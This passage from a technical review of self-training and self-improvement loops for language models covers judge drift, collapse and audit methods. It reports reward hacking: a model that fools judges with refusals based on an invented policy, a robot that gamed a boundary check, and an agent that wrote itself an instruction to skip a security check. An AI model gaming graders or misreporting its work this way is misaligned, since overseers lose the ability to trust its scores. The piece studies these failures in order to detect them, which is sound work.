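The theorem therefore can't explain the collapse. If majorities never changed, accuracy on the training problems would also level off instead of falling to almost nothing. Most of the majorities have to change before a model answers "1" everywhere, presumably because training on one problem alters the answers to others. He and colleagues checked that the majority stays the same by training on four problems, one at a time, with 1,024 samples each. This set-up prevents interference between problems, so the result supports the theorem for a single question but is weak evidence about a large training set.

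### Rise and fall

In their larger experiments, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO with five self-derived rewards. Training with majority voting at first matched or beat training with known answers on three competition tests. Later, accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. They varied the sampling temperature, batch size, KL penalty and number of samples, but nearly every setting eventually led to a decline. The most stable combination lasted about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data.

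How a run failed depended on the reward. Runs that used majority voting or a reward for favouring particular next words declined slowly. When the reward was the probability of the whole response, answers became very short, because that probability is the product of every token's probability. Ten tokens at 95% each have a joint probability of 60%, while a hundred tokens at 99% each have only 37%, so the short answer scores higher even though the model gives each of its tokens a lower probability. Averaging over tokens removes this advantage but rewards repetition, since a phrase that has already appeared several times is easy to predict. Models trained on averages padded their answers with repeated text.

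He and colleagues also trained the model separately on each of 25 problems to see whether training ever corrected its answers. Its most probable answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, training only made the answer that was already most probable more so.

### Why small training sets did not collapse

Whether a model collapsed depended on the size of its training set. He and colleagues trained models for 600 steps on sets of 32 to 16,384 problems. Models trained on 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, while those trained on 512 or more collapsed. The researchers suggest that a model can become certain about a few problems through small local changes, whereas satisfying the reward on thousands of problems changes its behaviour everywhere. The KL divergence supports this explanation, since it was only 0.057 nats after training on 32 problems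 and about twice that after training on 512.

Shafayat and colleagues saw the same stability when they trained on the 30 problems of a single competition, and they offer a simpler reason for it. The model soon gives the same answer to each problem every time, and without disagreement among its answers there is almost nothing to train on, so training nearly stops. This would also explain why the easy third of DAPO was safe, because the reward there came close to its maximum early on.

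That makes the vote reasonably safe for test-time training, where a model trains on the same questions it has to answer. But Shafayat and colleagues found only modest gains over taking a majority vote of the untrained model's answers.

One result makes the early gains harder to interpret. He and colleagues picked 32 problems on which the untrained model's majority answer was wrong. Training on them made the model certain of wrong answers, yet its accuracy on two competitions rose. Those gains can't have come from learning the answers. They mention other researchers' explanation that early gains come from learning the expected output format, which would fit this result. If so, part of the early rise in larger runs, before the fall, may not reflect better mathematics either.

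### The collapse step as a predictor

If collapse depends on how well a model's confidence matches the truth, we should be able to learn something about a model from how long it takes to collapse. The collapse step, as defined by He and colleagues, is the point in majority-vote training at which fewer than 1% of the rewards are correct. They measured it for seven models from the OLMo, Llama and Qwen families. Models that took longer to collapse also gained more from ordinary reinforcement learning with known answers. Measuring the collapse step used 5.6 times fewer tokens than training all seven models with known answers, and it predicted the gains better than a common alternative, which compares a model's accuracy over 256 attempts with its accuracy in one.

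The correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because it may mostly reflect a difference between two groups of models. With the fastest settings, three models collapsed after 14 to 22 steps and four after 112 to 195. According to He and colleagues, the method needs no known answers, but they define a reward's correctness by comparison with the true answer. A developer without answers would therefore need some other sign of collapse, such as the sudden jump in reward that Shafayat and colleagues saw.

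### Keeping minority answers alive

Developers often try to prevent collapse by rewarding variety. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, worked out how strong that incentive must be in a simplified case. A question has n possible answers, the reward for each is its current probability, and an extra term of strength c pulls all the probabilities towards equality. If c is below 1/n, the answer that was most common at the start almost always takes over. If c is above n/(4(n − 1)), the model ends up giving every answer equally often. Between these two values, the outcome depends on the starting point.

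With ten possible answers, the two limits are 0.10 and 0.28. Acting early requires less strength. If the leading answer has a probability of 20% and the other nine split the rest equally, a strength of 0.18 is enough to stop it from taking over. If the leading answer has already reached 40%, the strength needed is 0.27.

Hwang and Hwang also prove that a term which treats all answers alike never changes their order. Such a term can keep a correct minority answer among the samples but can't make it the majority answer. In their experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics, a bonus for rare answers prevented collapse and raised the chance of at least one right answer in 32 attempts, but accuracy on a single attempt was lower than without the bonus. The extra variety is therefore useful mainly to a developer who has some other way of picking out the right answer.

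### Checking instead of voting

The signal was more durable in experiments by He and colleagues, where the model checked its answers. They used Countdown, the number puzzle on which Simonds and colleagues had also tested self-judging. The model proposed an arithmetic expression and then judged whether it reached the target. After about 200 steps, the model began to exploit its judgements and they became less accurate, but they then recovered, and true performance rose throughout. Rewarding confidence on the same puzzles worked much less well.

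The model does the arithmetic itself, so no outside information enters the loop. Even so, He and colleagues count this as an external reward, because arithmetic determines whether an expression is right. A better description is that the task is much easier to check than to solve. The model also has to be able to follow the checking instructions. An instruction-tuned version improved from about 60% to over 80% with either of two wordings of those instructions, while the base version learned with only one.

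Self-judging did far worse on competition mathematics, where a wrong answer is harder to spot. Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on DAPO problems with different rewards and averaged its accuracy over six tests:

| Source of the reward | Average accuracy | At least one right answer in eight |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 25.7% | 54.8% |
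| Known answers | 38.9% | 55.5% |
| The model's own verdict | 13.4% | 22.5% |
| Share of answers that agree | 27.1% | 31.6% |
| Majority vote | 33.0% | 47.1% |
| Confidence in the next word | 33.7% | 48.3% |
| Votes across rephrased questions | 35.3% | 51.2% |
| Two models voting together | 37.5% | 52.8% |

The model that trained on its own verdicts lost about half its accuracy. The other self-derived rewards all raised average accuracy but lowered the chance of finding a right answer in eight attempts, as one would expect from sharpening.

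### Three sources of bias

Tan and colleagues trace the failures to three properties of the reward. Noise is how much the rewards differ from those based on known answers. Coupling is how closely the reward follows the model's own confidence. Skew is whether errors mostly reward wrong answers or mostly penalise right ones.

The 60/40 question shows how noise depends on the model. If the majority is right, a majority vote rewards every answer correctly. If the majority is wrong, it rewards every answer incorrectly, giving 1 to the 60% of answers that are wrong and 0 to the 40% that are right. A softer rule gives each answer a reward equal to the share of samples that agree with it. Its average error is 0.4 if the majority is right and 0.6 if it is wrong, so it does less harm than a majority vote when the majority is wrong but helps less when the majority is right. The softer rule performed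 worse in the table above.

To separate the three effects, Tan and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on simple arithmetic and corrupted the correct rewards in controlled ways. More noise slowed learning, lowered final accuracy and eventually caused collapse. For the same amount of noise, rewarding wrong answers did more damage than failing to reward right ones. Stronger coupling helped when the model's majority answer was right and hurt when it was wrong. In ordinary self-rewarded runs, noise built up over time, and most of it came from over-rewarding wrong answers.

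Their remedy, RLER, trains two models side by side and pools eight answers from each. The reward is close to a majority vote when the pooled answers agree confidently and closer to the softer rule when they don't. RLER also trains on fewer of the answers that look like confident mistakes, and it merges the two models at the end. Its average accuracy came within 1.4 points of the accuracy from training with known answers.

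Pooling across models weakens the link between a model's reward and its own confidence, but similar models can still make the same mistake, as the judges in Zhou's panels did. When the pooled majority was wrong, choosing answers carefully reduced the noise only from 65.5% to 50.5%.

### Training the judge as well

In Yuan and colleagues' self-rewarding loop, the judge improved only as a side effect. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) describes an attempt to train the judge directly. Llama 3 8B wrote seven answers to each prompt and graded each answer 11 times. The same model then acted as a "meta-judge", comparing pairs of gradings for the answer with the most inconsistent grades and choosing the better grading in each pair. DPO then trained the model on both the preferred answers and the preferred gradings.

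Over four rounds, the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, adjusted for answer length, rose from 22.9% to 39.4%. The same procedure without training the judge reached 35.5%. This is some evidence for the good feedback, although GPT-4 also judged the comparisons. The judge improved less clearly. On 170 pairs of answers, it agreed with GPT-4 57.4% of the time at the end, compared with 56.0% for the original Llama, a difference well within the margin of error. Its agreement with human rankings rose only temporarily.

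Meanwhile, the meta-judge became strongly biased toward higher scores. When two gradings gave different scores, it chose the higher one 63% of the time at first and 98% of the time after a round of training. Training on those choices taught the judge to give higher scores. After two rounds, its average score for answers written by the original model had risen from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5. The original model hadn't changed, so the rise came from the judge. The researchers trained the judge only in the first two of the four rounds, and they report that the meta-judge's growing preference for whichever grading came first prevented further improvement.

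Sarr (2026), in *A Tiny, Exact Lab for Judge-Policy Self-Play*, reproduced this kind of drift in a system small enough to measure exactly. A small network produced sequences of four symbols, and another, the judge, scored them. Each of the 4,096 possible sequences had a fixed true quality that the judge couldn't see. When both networks trained on the current outputs, true quality rose in the first round and then stayed almost flat, while the judge's score climbed throughout. Within three rounds the outputs had almost no variety left, so the judge was learning from an increasingly narrow set of examples.

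Freezing the judge barely raised final quality, to 1.61 from 1.59 when it changed at every step. Updating it once every ten model updates gave 1.91. Adding regular corrections from a small sample of true scores gave 1.98, and correcting the judge continuously towards the truth gave 2.21. Sarr reports the best of several settings for each remedy, so small differences mean little. Still, the results suggest that it matters how fast the judge changes and what it learns from, and that change is not the problem in itself.

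Other work supports keeping the judge up to date. *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) reports that gains were larger when the evaluator trained on the current model's responses, and that further training on an older model's responses could make the evaluator worse. In *JET* (2026), the evolved judge's errors were about 24% smaller than the fixed original's when both scored the same attempts that partly completed a task, but the original was still more accurate on complete failures. A retrained judge can thus get better at scoring the model's current outputs and worse at scoring others.

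### Self-play that narrows to familiar problems

In self-play, one copy of the model, the proposer, writes problems and another, the solver, attempts them. The filter usually keeps problems that the solver gets right some of the time, so it changes whenever the solver does. This should make the problems steadily harder, but it also makes the solver's score depend on which problems the proposer writes.

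Suppose a solver is right on 90% of problems in two familiar topics and 50% in eight others. If the proposer covers all ten topics equally, the solver scores 58%. If the proposer later draws 90% of its problems from the two familiar topics, the score rises to 86%, even though the solver hasn't improved on any topic.

*OCNR*, a 2026 paper on self-play, describes this narrowing as one reason runs improve at first and then get worse. Its remedy is a detector that learns what earlier training problems looked like and penalises the proposer for writing similar ones. *OpenSIR* (2025) found that problems clustered in a few narrow areas unless the proposer earned a reward for variety. The reward nearly doubled the number of mathematical concepts covered and improved accuracy. Because problems can vary within each round and still cover the same topics every round, the method in *Preventing Curriculum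 Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems* (2026) carries its count of past topics from one round to the next. It adds a bonus for rare topics, but only if the problem is neither trivial nor apparently unsolvable, so that the proposer can't earn the bonus with nonsense.

The solver's answers lose variety as well. In *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025), variety fell more slowly when the proposer stayed frozen, possibly only because the model received fewer updates. Rewards don't reveal the problem. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) reports that rewards can improve steadily while the amount of learnable structure in the generated problems swings widely or degenerates.

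### Comparing scores from successive judges

If a judge gave last month's model 4.1 and a new version of the judge gives this month's model 4.7, the model may have improved, or the new judge may give higher scores to outputs of the same quality. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, describe three ways a judge's standard can change. The whole scale can move up or down, the judge can weigh its criteria differently and so rank some outputs in a different order, or it can start giving nearly all outputs the same score.

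Researchers measured changes in the filter by having old and new versions of three open models score the same research proposals. Developers had released these versions as ordinary updates, so the study did not involve a self-training loop.

| Change of judge | Change in average score, in standard deviations | Share of the top 30% that changed | Pairs with tied scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 more generous | 37% | 18% |
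| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 stricter (could be chance) | 39% | 26% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 more generous | 59% | 86% |

The new Mistral judge gave 93% of the proposals the same score, even though it still wrote a specific assessment of each. Some of the turnover in the other two rows is random, since a judge doesn't always give the same proposal the same score twice. But adjusting the old scores to the new scale removed less than 8% of the disagreement about individual proposals, because correcting the average doesn't undo changes in their order.

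How the filter changes also determines what happens in training. If every score rises by the same amount, a loop that only compares answers with one another, as DPO does, is unaffected, but a loop that keeps every answer scoring above 4 out of 5 would start to keep worse ones. If nearly all scores are equal, neither loop has much basis for choosing between answers.

Re-scoring old outputs with the new judge separates the two explanations for a higher score:

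change in score = (new judge on new outputs − new judge on old outputs) + (new judge on old outputs − old judge on old outputs).

The first bracket compares the old and new outputs by the same standard, and the second is the change in the standard. Suppose the old judge gave the old outputs 4.1, and the new judge gives the old outputs 4.7 and the new ones 4.8. Of the 0.7-point rise, 0.6 comes from the judge and 0.1 from the outputs. Even the 0.1 is uncertain, because a judge that scores almost everything near 5 has little room to score better outputs higher.

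The comparison shows that the standard has changed, but not which standard is better. Determining that requires human labels for the old outputs. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) had the current judge regularly re-score a fixed set of human-labelled items while it also scored new outputs. Because the set is fixed, a lasting change in the gap between the judge's scores and the human labels must come from the judge. When Li switched the judge from one version of Gemini to another, this method correctly identified the judge as the cause in all 60 runs.

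A fixed set of old outputs can't reveal every drop in a judge's accuracy, however. *PromptOps* (2026) points out that an unchanged judge can come to agree less with people if the outputs it scores change. A model that has learned a new way to make wrong answers look right could fool the judge on every new output, while the judge's scores on the old ones stayed the same.

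## How to measure the gap between filter score and real quality

To find out whether a model has found a new way to fool the judge, the developer has to grade its newest outputs a second time by other means, because re-scoring old outputs can't show this. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, call this second grading an audit and set two conditions for it. The audit tasks must not have influenced any of the developer's choices, including which saved version of the model to report, and the audit grader must not share the filter's systematic errors. Zhou's comparison with known answers on separate questions met both conditions.

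Self-training adds a third condition. The developer needs to audit every generation, because accuracy can rise for a few generations and then fall. If accuracy goes from 60% to 81% and back to 60%, a developer who audits only the first and last models would see no change and miss the best model.

New tasks are not enough on their own to measure the gap. Chen and colleagues cite a robotics study whose loop accepted a change only after it passed replays, trials in new scenes and a held-out task. In 123 rounds, the robot never completed the task it was meant to learn. The program that checked the robot's reach used a sphere as the boundary, and the agent had learned to stop exactly on its surface.

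### Improvements made of noise

Chen and colleagues work out what a developer would see if a loop scored its starting system and 99 proposed replacements on the same development tasks, adopting any proposal that scored higher than the current version. They assume that every proposal is exactly as good as the starting system and that the scores differ only through independent random errors with standard deviation σ.

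The loop adopts a proposal when its score is the highest so far. Among the first i scores, each is equally likely to be the highest, so the i-th score sets a new record with probability 1/i. The starting system has the first score and the proposals have scores 2 to 100, so the expected number of adopted proposals is

1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 ≈ 4.2.

The version with the highest of all 100 scores survives. If the errors are normally distributed, the apparent gain is on average 2.51 standard deviations (σ), because that is how far the highest of 100 draws is expected to be above the mean.

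For example, if the system gets 60% of 500 development tasks right, σ is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 500), or about 2.2 percentage points. The developer would see about four successive improvements and a total gain of 5.5 points. With 1,000 proposals, the gain would be about 7 points. In both cases, the expected gain on new tasks is zero.

Real loops usually produce less noise than this, because successive versions tend to fail on the same hard tasks. If their errors were perfectly correlated, the loop would adopt nothing. A developer can measure the effect in a particular loop by running a null control, with shuffled scores or proposals that can't help. Any measured gain in that run comes from selection.

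A held-out set also stops being held out if the developer consults it in every round. In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) distinguish three causes of false acceptances. Picking the best of several candidates favours lucky ones, and testing in many rounds creates more chances for a lucky result. Both would happen even with new test data every time. The third cause is reuse of the same set. Later candidates build on whatever did well on it, so they come to fit its quirks.

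In one experiment, a language model repeatedly modified a program that classified forest land, with up to eight proposals in each of 200 rounds. The loop scored every proposal on the same 2,000 test examples, and another 50,000 examples showed whether each accepted change was a real improvement. When the loop accepted the best scorer in each round, 75 of about 390 accepted changes over 30 runs were not real improvements. But the reused set overstated the final gain by only 0.43 points, and the real gain was 7.04. Noise caused many wrong decisions but had little effect on the final result because there were large real gains to find. A loop close to its limit would mostly be selecting noise.

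The proposed remedy, REUSE, returns only the decision to accept or reject, not the scores, and requires stronger evidence as the number of possible past decisions grows. It made no false acceptances in 30 runs and reached the same final quality, with a gain of 7.02 points. Dividing the permitted error equally among all 1,600 possible comparisons also prevented false acceptances, but it was so strict that the gain was only 2.35 points. With 10,000 test examples, the gain under that simpler rule was 6.90 points.

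### When the audit shares the judge's errors

A grader can be wrong in the same direction as the filter, however new the tasks are. Chen and colleagues write the filter's systematic error as a bias b, such as a preference for confident or long answers, and suppose that the audit grader has a fraction λ of that bias. If the remaining audit errors average out to zero, then

audited gain = true gain + λ · (bias at the end − bias at the start).

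Suppose the judge overrates the model by 10 points before training and by 30 points afterwards, while true quality rises by 2 points:

| λ | Gain the audit reports | Part that is real |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (an answer key) | 2 points | 2 points |
| 0.3 | 8 points | 2 points |
| 0.6 | 14 points | 2 points |
| 1 (the same judge) | 22 points | 2 points |

If true quality had fallen by 5 points instead, an audit with λ = 0.3 would still show a gain of 1 point. Adding more audit tasks would only narrow the interval around this wrong estimate.

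A developer can estimate λ on tasks with known answers by comparing how much each grader's overstatement grows during training. In Zhou's main experiment, the training judge's pass rate rose by 22 points while accuracy stayed flat. About 80% of the answers were wrong, and the share of these that the outside judges accepted rose by 9 points for Llama and 16 for Gemma. If these judges accepted right answers at a constant rate, λ was very roughly 0.3 for Llama and 0.6 for Gemma. Both judges came from different developers than the Qwen model being trained, so using another developer's judge lowers λ but doesn't bring it to zero.

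Estimating λ requires a reference measure of quality whose errors are unrelated to the filter's bias. Without one, the developer has to guess λ, which is common for open-ended tasks.

### What published studies report

To find out how often researchers meet these conditions, Chen and colleagues read 114 studies posted by mid-October 2026. Each study described a working self-improvement loop and used "recursive self-improvement" or a close variant in its title or abstract. In 90 of them, the researchers called their own system recursively self-improving.

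Of those 90 studies, 60% tested the result on tasks not used for selection. Another 30% also tested on tasks outside the development set, but they had used those tasks for some selection, tested only part of the main result on held-out tasks, or left the separation unclear. Only 22% audited two or more repeated runs of the whole loop.

The real figures are probably lower. An AI assistant did most of the coding, and a human independently coded a random sample. Where the two disagreed, a third reader sided with the human in 174 of 177 cases. Among the self-described recursive systems in that sample, 45% used separate test tasks and 14% audited repeated runs. These figures count only the tests that studies reported, so researchers may have run others.

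The most useful evidence on whether filter scores track quality is a filter score and an audit score for each round. Only 10 of the 90 studies reported this, and only 17 ran a null control. Of the 25 studies with at least some open-ended outputs, one used only human raters for its audit, and most used a mixture of graders.

When researchers reported both kinds of score, the two often differed. In one case that Chen and colleagues collected, a coding agent improved by 42.4 points, from 50.8% to 93.2%, on the tasks its loop used, but by only 10.0 and 13.3 points on two separate benchmarks. In another, a winning candidate's first evaluation was higher than the average of its later ones in 19 of 23 comparisons, as one would expect if luck had helped it win.

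Repeated runs matter for the same reason. In *MedForge-RSI*, Chen and Feng (2026) tested 49 configurations of a system that detects fake medical images and improves its own tools and notes. They found that the best result from a single run often did not recur when the system learned from a different sequence of images.

### A judge sealed off from the loop

In *Keep or Roll Back?*, Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026) measured the gap at each generation in systems that control robots and cars. They scored every new version with both the loop's own judge and a sealed judge, an evaluator outside the loop whose data, parameters and schedule are hidden from the training process. They then compared the gains in the two scores.

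The difference between the two gains is one generation's proxy drift. Huang and colleagues split it into two parts:

reported gain − sealed gain = (reported gain − true gain on the loop's own tasks) + (true gain on the loop's own tasks − sealed gain).

They call the first bracket judge error, meaning that the loop's judge mismeasured performance on the tasks it scored. They call the second the transfer gap, meaning that the model improved on those tasks but not as much on new ones. A better judge reduces only the first, because scoring the loop's own tasks more accurately doesn't show how the model will do on other tasks.

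In the first experiment, a simulated robot arm placed groceries in a basket. A classifier judged from the final camera images whether each attempt had succeeded, and the model trained on the attempts the classifier approved. The sealed judge used the simulator's record of whether the object was in the basket, on attempts with new starting conditions from the same distribution. The gap between the two scores therefore came from the classifier's errors.

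In one generation, the classifier accepted 65 of 196 failures. In the failures the researchers illustrate, the gripper was still holding the can at the edge of the basket, which looked almost the same as success. An unchanged copy of the original classifier made the same mistake on them, so the weakness was there from the start. However, only 5 of 90 generations improved under the classifier but got worse under the sealed judge. Letting the classifier decide which versions to keep also did little harm on average. On familiar starting positions, the final models improved by 21 points under the classifier and 18 under the sealed judge. On new ones, they improved by 2 points under the classifier and 6 under the sealed judge.

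The results were worse in the driving experiment, where a model proposed 20 paths for each camera image, a learned critic picked one, and the model trained on the picks. The loop used images from Las Vegas, Pittsburgh and Singapore, while the sealed judge used a rule-based driving score from 0 to 1 on images from Boston. In 10 of 45 generations, the critic's score rose while the sealed judge's score fell. When the critic was trained on its own preferences, the first generation's drift was 0.095, of which 0.070 was judge error.

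After that, the critics became too pessimistic. Across all 45 generations, judge error averaged about −0.05 and the transfer gap about +0.04. These two substantial problems almost cancel, so a developer who looked only at the total might have concluded that the critic was accurate.

The transfer gap is clearest in runs that began with a fully trained public model. Its new versions gained 0.047 to 0.058 on the loop's own evaluation images but lost 0.075 to 0.107 in Boston. Even with exact scores on its own images, the loop would have kept 8 of 15 versions, all of which were worse in Boston. About 70% of the drop also appeared on new drives in the original three cities, so the change of city was not the main cause.

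### Keeping a version or rolling it back

To decide whether to keep a new version, the sealed judge runs it and the current version on the same tasks. For each task, d is the new version's score minus the current one's. If developers repeatedly check the average of d with an ordinary confidence interval and stop when the result looks good, a lucky streak can lead them to accept a version that is no better. Huang and colleagues therefore use a sequential test, which remains valid however often developers check.

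The test works like a bet. In a simplified version, a gambler who believes the new version is better starts with 1 unit of money, and each task multiplies it by

1 + 0.5 · d.

If the new version is no better, the bet doesn't make money on average, so the chance that the money ever reaches 20 units is at most 1 in 20. If the new version succeeds on all of the first eight tasks where the two versions' results differ, the money reaches 1.5⁸, or about 26 units. That passes the 20-unit threshold, so the test accepts the new version.

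For every possible size of gain, the full test bets in both directions and adjusts the size of its bets. The gains that no bet has refuted form an interval, which shrinks as results come in. The test keeps the new version once the whole interval is above zero and rejects it once the whole interval is below zero. If neither happens before the task budget runs out, the loop rolls back to the current version. With the settings in the study, the chance of accepting a version that is no better, or rejecting one that is no worse, is at most 5% per generation.

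Huang and colleagues checked the test on 76 pairs of driving models whose differences they had measured on the full set of Boston images. It accepted 11 of 12 real gains, none of 59 losses, and none of 5 pairs with almost no difference.

They also built a driving loop in which real progress was easy because the model learned from recorded human driving. The sealed test accepted all 11 versions that improved directly on the starting model, while the critic accepted one. The driving score rose from 0.638 to 0.674 with the sealed test, 0.649 with the critic, and 0.689 with true scores on the loop's own images. These gains did carry over to Boston. However, the sealed test left all 21 later versions undecided, including some that were slightly better, so a test that protects against bad versions can also miss small real gains.

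A developer who can fix the number of tasks in advance may not need the sequential test. An ordinary interval on 50 randomly chosen drives accepted an average of 10.8 of the 12 real gains and used 22% of the images. The sequential test accepted an average of 11.2 but used 53% of the images. However, when the researchers checked the ordinary interval after every ten drives, it accepted 5.9% of pairs with no gain, more than twice its nominal 2.5%.

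The final experiment used a full-size van on a real road to compare a published driving model before and after a training step that had raised its simulator score. In six blind pairs of drives, the later version got further into a left-hand curve every time, by an average of 10 metres, but neither version completed the curve. This suggests that the later version really was better, but the sequential test, which has to bound the size of the gain, was still inconclusive.

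An accepted gain applies only to tasks like those in the sealed set. The test also tends to overstate the size of the gain, because it stops when the results happen to look good, so the size needs a separate measurement.

### When a stronger judge is the reference

Simulators determine what happened to a robot arm or car, but for essays and advice, developers often use a stronger language model as the reference. Liu and colleagues show how badly this can fail. They treated OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as the "gold-standard" judge and used its scores to train smaller judges from the Qwen3 family, some of which scored immediately while others reasoned first. They then trained several language models against the small judges and had the gold-standard judge score the models' answers to 1,000 new prompts.

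The gold-standard score rose and then fell, as usual, for models trained against judges that didn't reason. It kept rising for models trained against judges that had learned to reason from the gold-standard judge, with a sharp increase after 700 to 1,000 training steps. Based on the scores alone, the reasoning judges appeared to have solved the problem.

The researchers then read more than 100 answers from a trained Llama model with 8 billion parameters. The model had learned to persuade the judge that refusing to answer was correct, and it used the same strategy consistently. For example, when a prompt asked for 350 words on habits to change to be successful, the model refused, citing a "platform policy" against writing text. It then added a line marking the end of its response, a note that the refusal was correct, and an invented policy that banned exactly this request.

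The trick also worked on another judge, GPT-4.1, which scores models on the public benchmark Arena-Hard by comparing their answers with those of a reference model. The refusing Llama scored 89.6% on the creative-writing part, above Gemini 2.5 (85.2%) and close to OpenAI's o3 (92.4%), but 39.1% on the hard prompts. A second Llama, trained against a judge that compared pairs of answers, learned similar tricks and scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts.

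This audit used new prompts, another judge and a different scoring format, but a nearly useless model still scored among the best. In the shared-bias formula, λ was high. That is unsurprising for the gold-standard judge, which had taught the training judge how to reason, but more surprising for GPT-4.1, which had no part in the training. Liu and colleagues also rewrote the gold-standard judge's instructions several times to warn it about the trick, but the judge still failed to detect it.

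Testing the judges on ordinary answers beforehand would not have revealed the problem either:

| Small judge | Agreement with the gold-standard judge (100 = perfect) | Gold-standard score of models trained against it |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rises, then falls |
| The same, with a grading guide for each prompt | 89.7 | Rises, then falls |
| 8 billion, reasoning learned by trial and error | 86.0 | Rises, then falls |
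| 4 billion, reasoning learned from the gold-standard judge | 85.9 | Keeps rising |

The last two judges agreed with the gold-standard judge equally well but had opposite effects in training. A high score from a stronger judge doesn't prove that the outputs are good. The easiest protection is to read some of them. If a trick appears in 3% of outputs, a random sample of 100 has about a 95% chance of including at least one example.

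### Human labels and corrected scores

People can rarely grade everything, so a common approach for open-ended work is to have them grade a sample and use it to correct the judge's scores. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates the judge's true-positive and false-positive rates from such a sample. Solving the formula for the pass rate then gives

true accuracy = (pass rate − false-positive rate) / (true-positive rate − false-positive rate).

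For the original filter in the first worked example, the formula gives (66 − 30) / (90 − 30), or 60%, which is correct. For the worsened filter, which passes 78% of outputs, the formula still gives 60% if the developer uses the new error rates. With the old rates, it gives 80%, which is further from the truth than the raw 78%. The developer therefore needs new labels on each generation's outputs.

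*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found the same problem with real models. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judge, Mistral Large, rated Gemma 12.7 points worse. Correcting both models' scores with one shared pair of error rates made Gemma look 33 points worse, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. The judge's two rates differed by 38 points on Qwen's answers but only 9 on Gemma's, so one correction couldn't fit both. The correction also divides by the difference between the rates, so a small difference magnifies every error.

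A safer method starts from the human labels and uses the judge only to make them more precise:

estimate = average human label + w · (judge's average on all outputs − judge's average on the labelled ones).

The labelled outputs must come from the model under test. The weight w shrinks towards zero if the judge's verdicts are unrelated to the human ones, so a useless judge does little harm to the estimate. In the biology comparison, this method got the direction right but put Gemma's lead at about 15 points, three times its true size. Fiedler advises making a weaker claim when a judge is this poor, because no formula can fully correct for its errors.

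The benefit also shrinks as training makes the filter worse. In the example, 400 human labels combined with the original filter's scores on a large number of outputs give about the same precision as 650 human labels alone. With the worsened filter, they give about the same precision as only 460.

### An audit plan for five generations

Suppose a developer uses a judge to filter a model's solutions to problems with known answers. The developer uses the answers only for the audit. The model starts at 60% accuracy, and the developer plans five generations.

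**Sample size.** Both the current and the new version should attempt the same tasks, because this removes most of the noise from task difficulty. If they get different results on a share d of the tasks, then testing each generation at the 1% level, with an 80% chance of detecting a real gain, takes about

n = 11.7 · d / gain².

The 1% level keeps the chance of any wrong decision over five generations to about 5%. With d = 20%, the developer needs:

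| Smallest gain to detect | Tasks per generation |
|---|---|
| 5 points | 930 |
| 3 points | 2,600 |
| 2 points | 5,800 |
| 1 point | 23,400 |

A target of 3 points is a reasonable compromise. The developer sets aside 13,000 tasks before training, 2,600 for each generation, and stores them where the training code can't read them. The loop receives only the decision to keep or roll back.

The audit program can fail too. Chen and Feng describe a five-character mistake in their scoring code that let every proposal through for a day without warning. They now ignore a round's test if the unchanged system fails to reproduce at least 70% of the predictions already known to be correct. In this plan, the developer could add 50 answers known to be right and 50 known to be wrong to each audit, and discard the results if the program misgrades any of them.

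The audit should also cover properties that the filter doesn't measure. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which faulty benchmark tasks led an agent to write an instruction to skip a security check on web connections. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on ordinary tasks, even after further improvement on a clean benchmark. A test of whether the code ran would probably have missed the security flaw.

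**What to plot.** For each generation, the developer plots these quantities, measured on the audit tasks unless stated otherwise:

- The filter's pass rate, true accuracy and the score gap between them.
- The filter's true-positive and false-positive rates.
- The generation-verification gap, which shows whether filtering still helps.
- True accuracy on a sample of the loop's own tasks, if the developer can get it, to separate judge error from the transfer gap.

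With 2,600 tasks, the 95% interval around an accuracy of 60% is about ±2 points. In the earlier example, where the filter became easier to fool, the developer would measure a score gap of 6 ± 1.6 points before training and 18 ± 2.0 points afterwards. The false-positive rate would rise from 30 ± 3% to 60 ± 3%. These changes are far too large to be chance, so the developer could use the plots to tell whether the filter had become worse or the model had become better.

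The developer keeps the new version only if the whole 99% interval for the change in true accuracy is above zero. If the whole interval is below zero, the developer rolls back and stops. If the interval includes zero, the developer rolls back and tries once more with newly generated data and new audit tasks, because the test misses a real 3-point gain one time in five. The test would miss such a gain twice in a row only 4% of the time, so after a second failure the developer stops or changes the filter.

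Applied to the earlier example of persuasive errors, the rule would typically give:

| New version | Mean filter score | True accuracy | Change in accuracy (99% interval) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.86 | 75% | +15 ± 2 points | Keep |
| 2 | 0.97 | 81% | +6 ± 2 points | Keep |
| 3 | 1.03 | 81% | 0 ± 2 points | Roll back |
| 3, second attempt | 1.03 | 81% | 0 ± 2 points | Roll back and stop |

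The developer ends with a model that is right 81% of the time and avoids the later collapse, even though the filter score was still rising. Measuring the generation-verification gap would have given an earlier warning, because the outputs the filter selected from version 2 were no better than the rest.

The developer should also repeat the whole five-generation loop, because the score inflated in only three of Zhou's five runs with Gemma. If the true rate is 60%, there is a 40% chance that a single run will show no inflation, but only a 6% chance that three runs will all show none.

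**If tasks are scarce.** The developer can reuse one set of 2,600 tasks under the rule of Sun and colleagues, as long as the loop learns nothing but the decisions. For one new version per generation, the smallest gain that the rule can reliably detect is about

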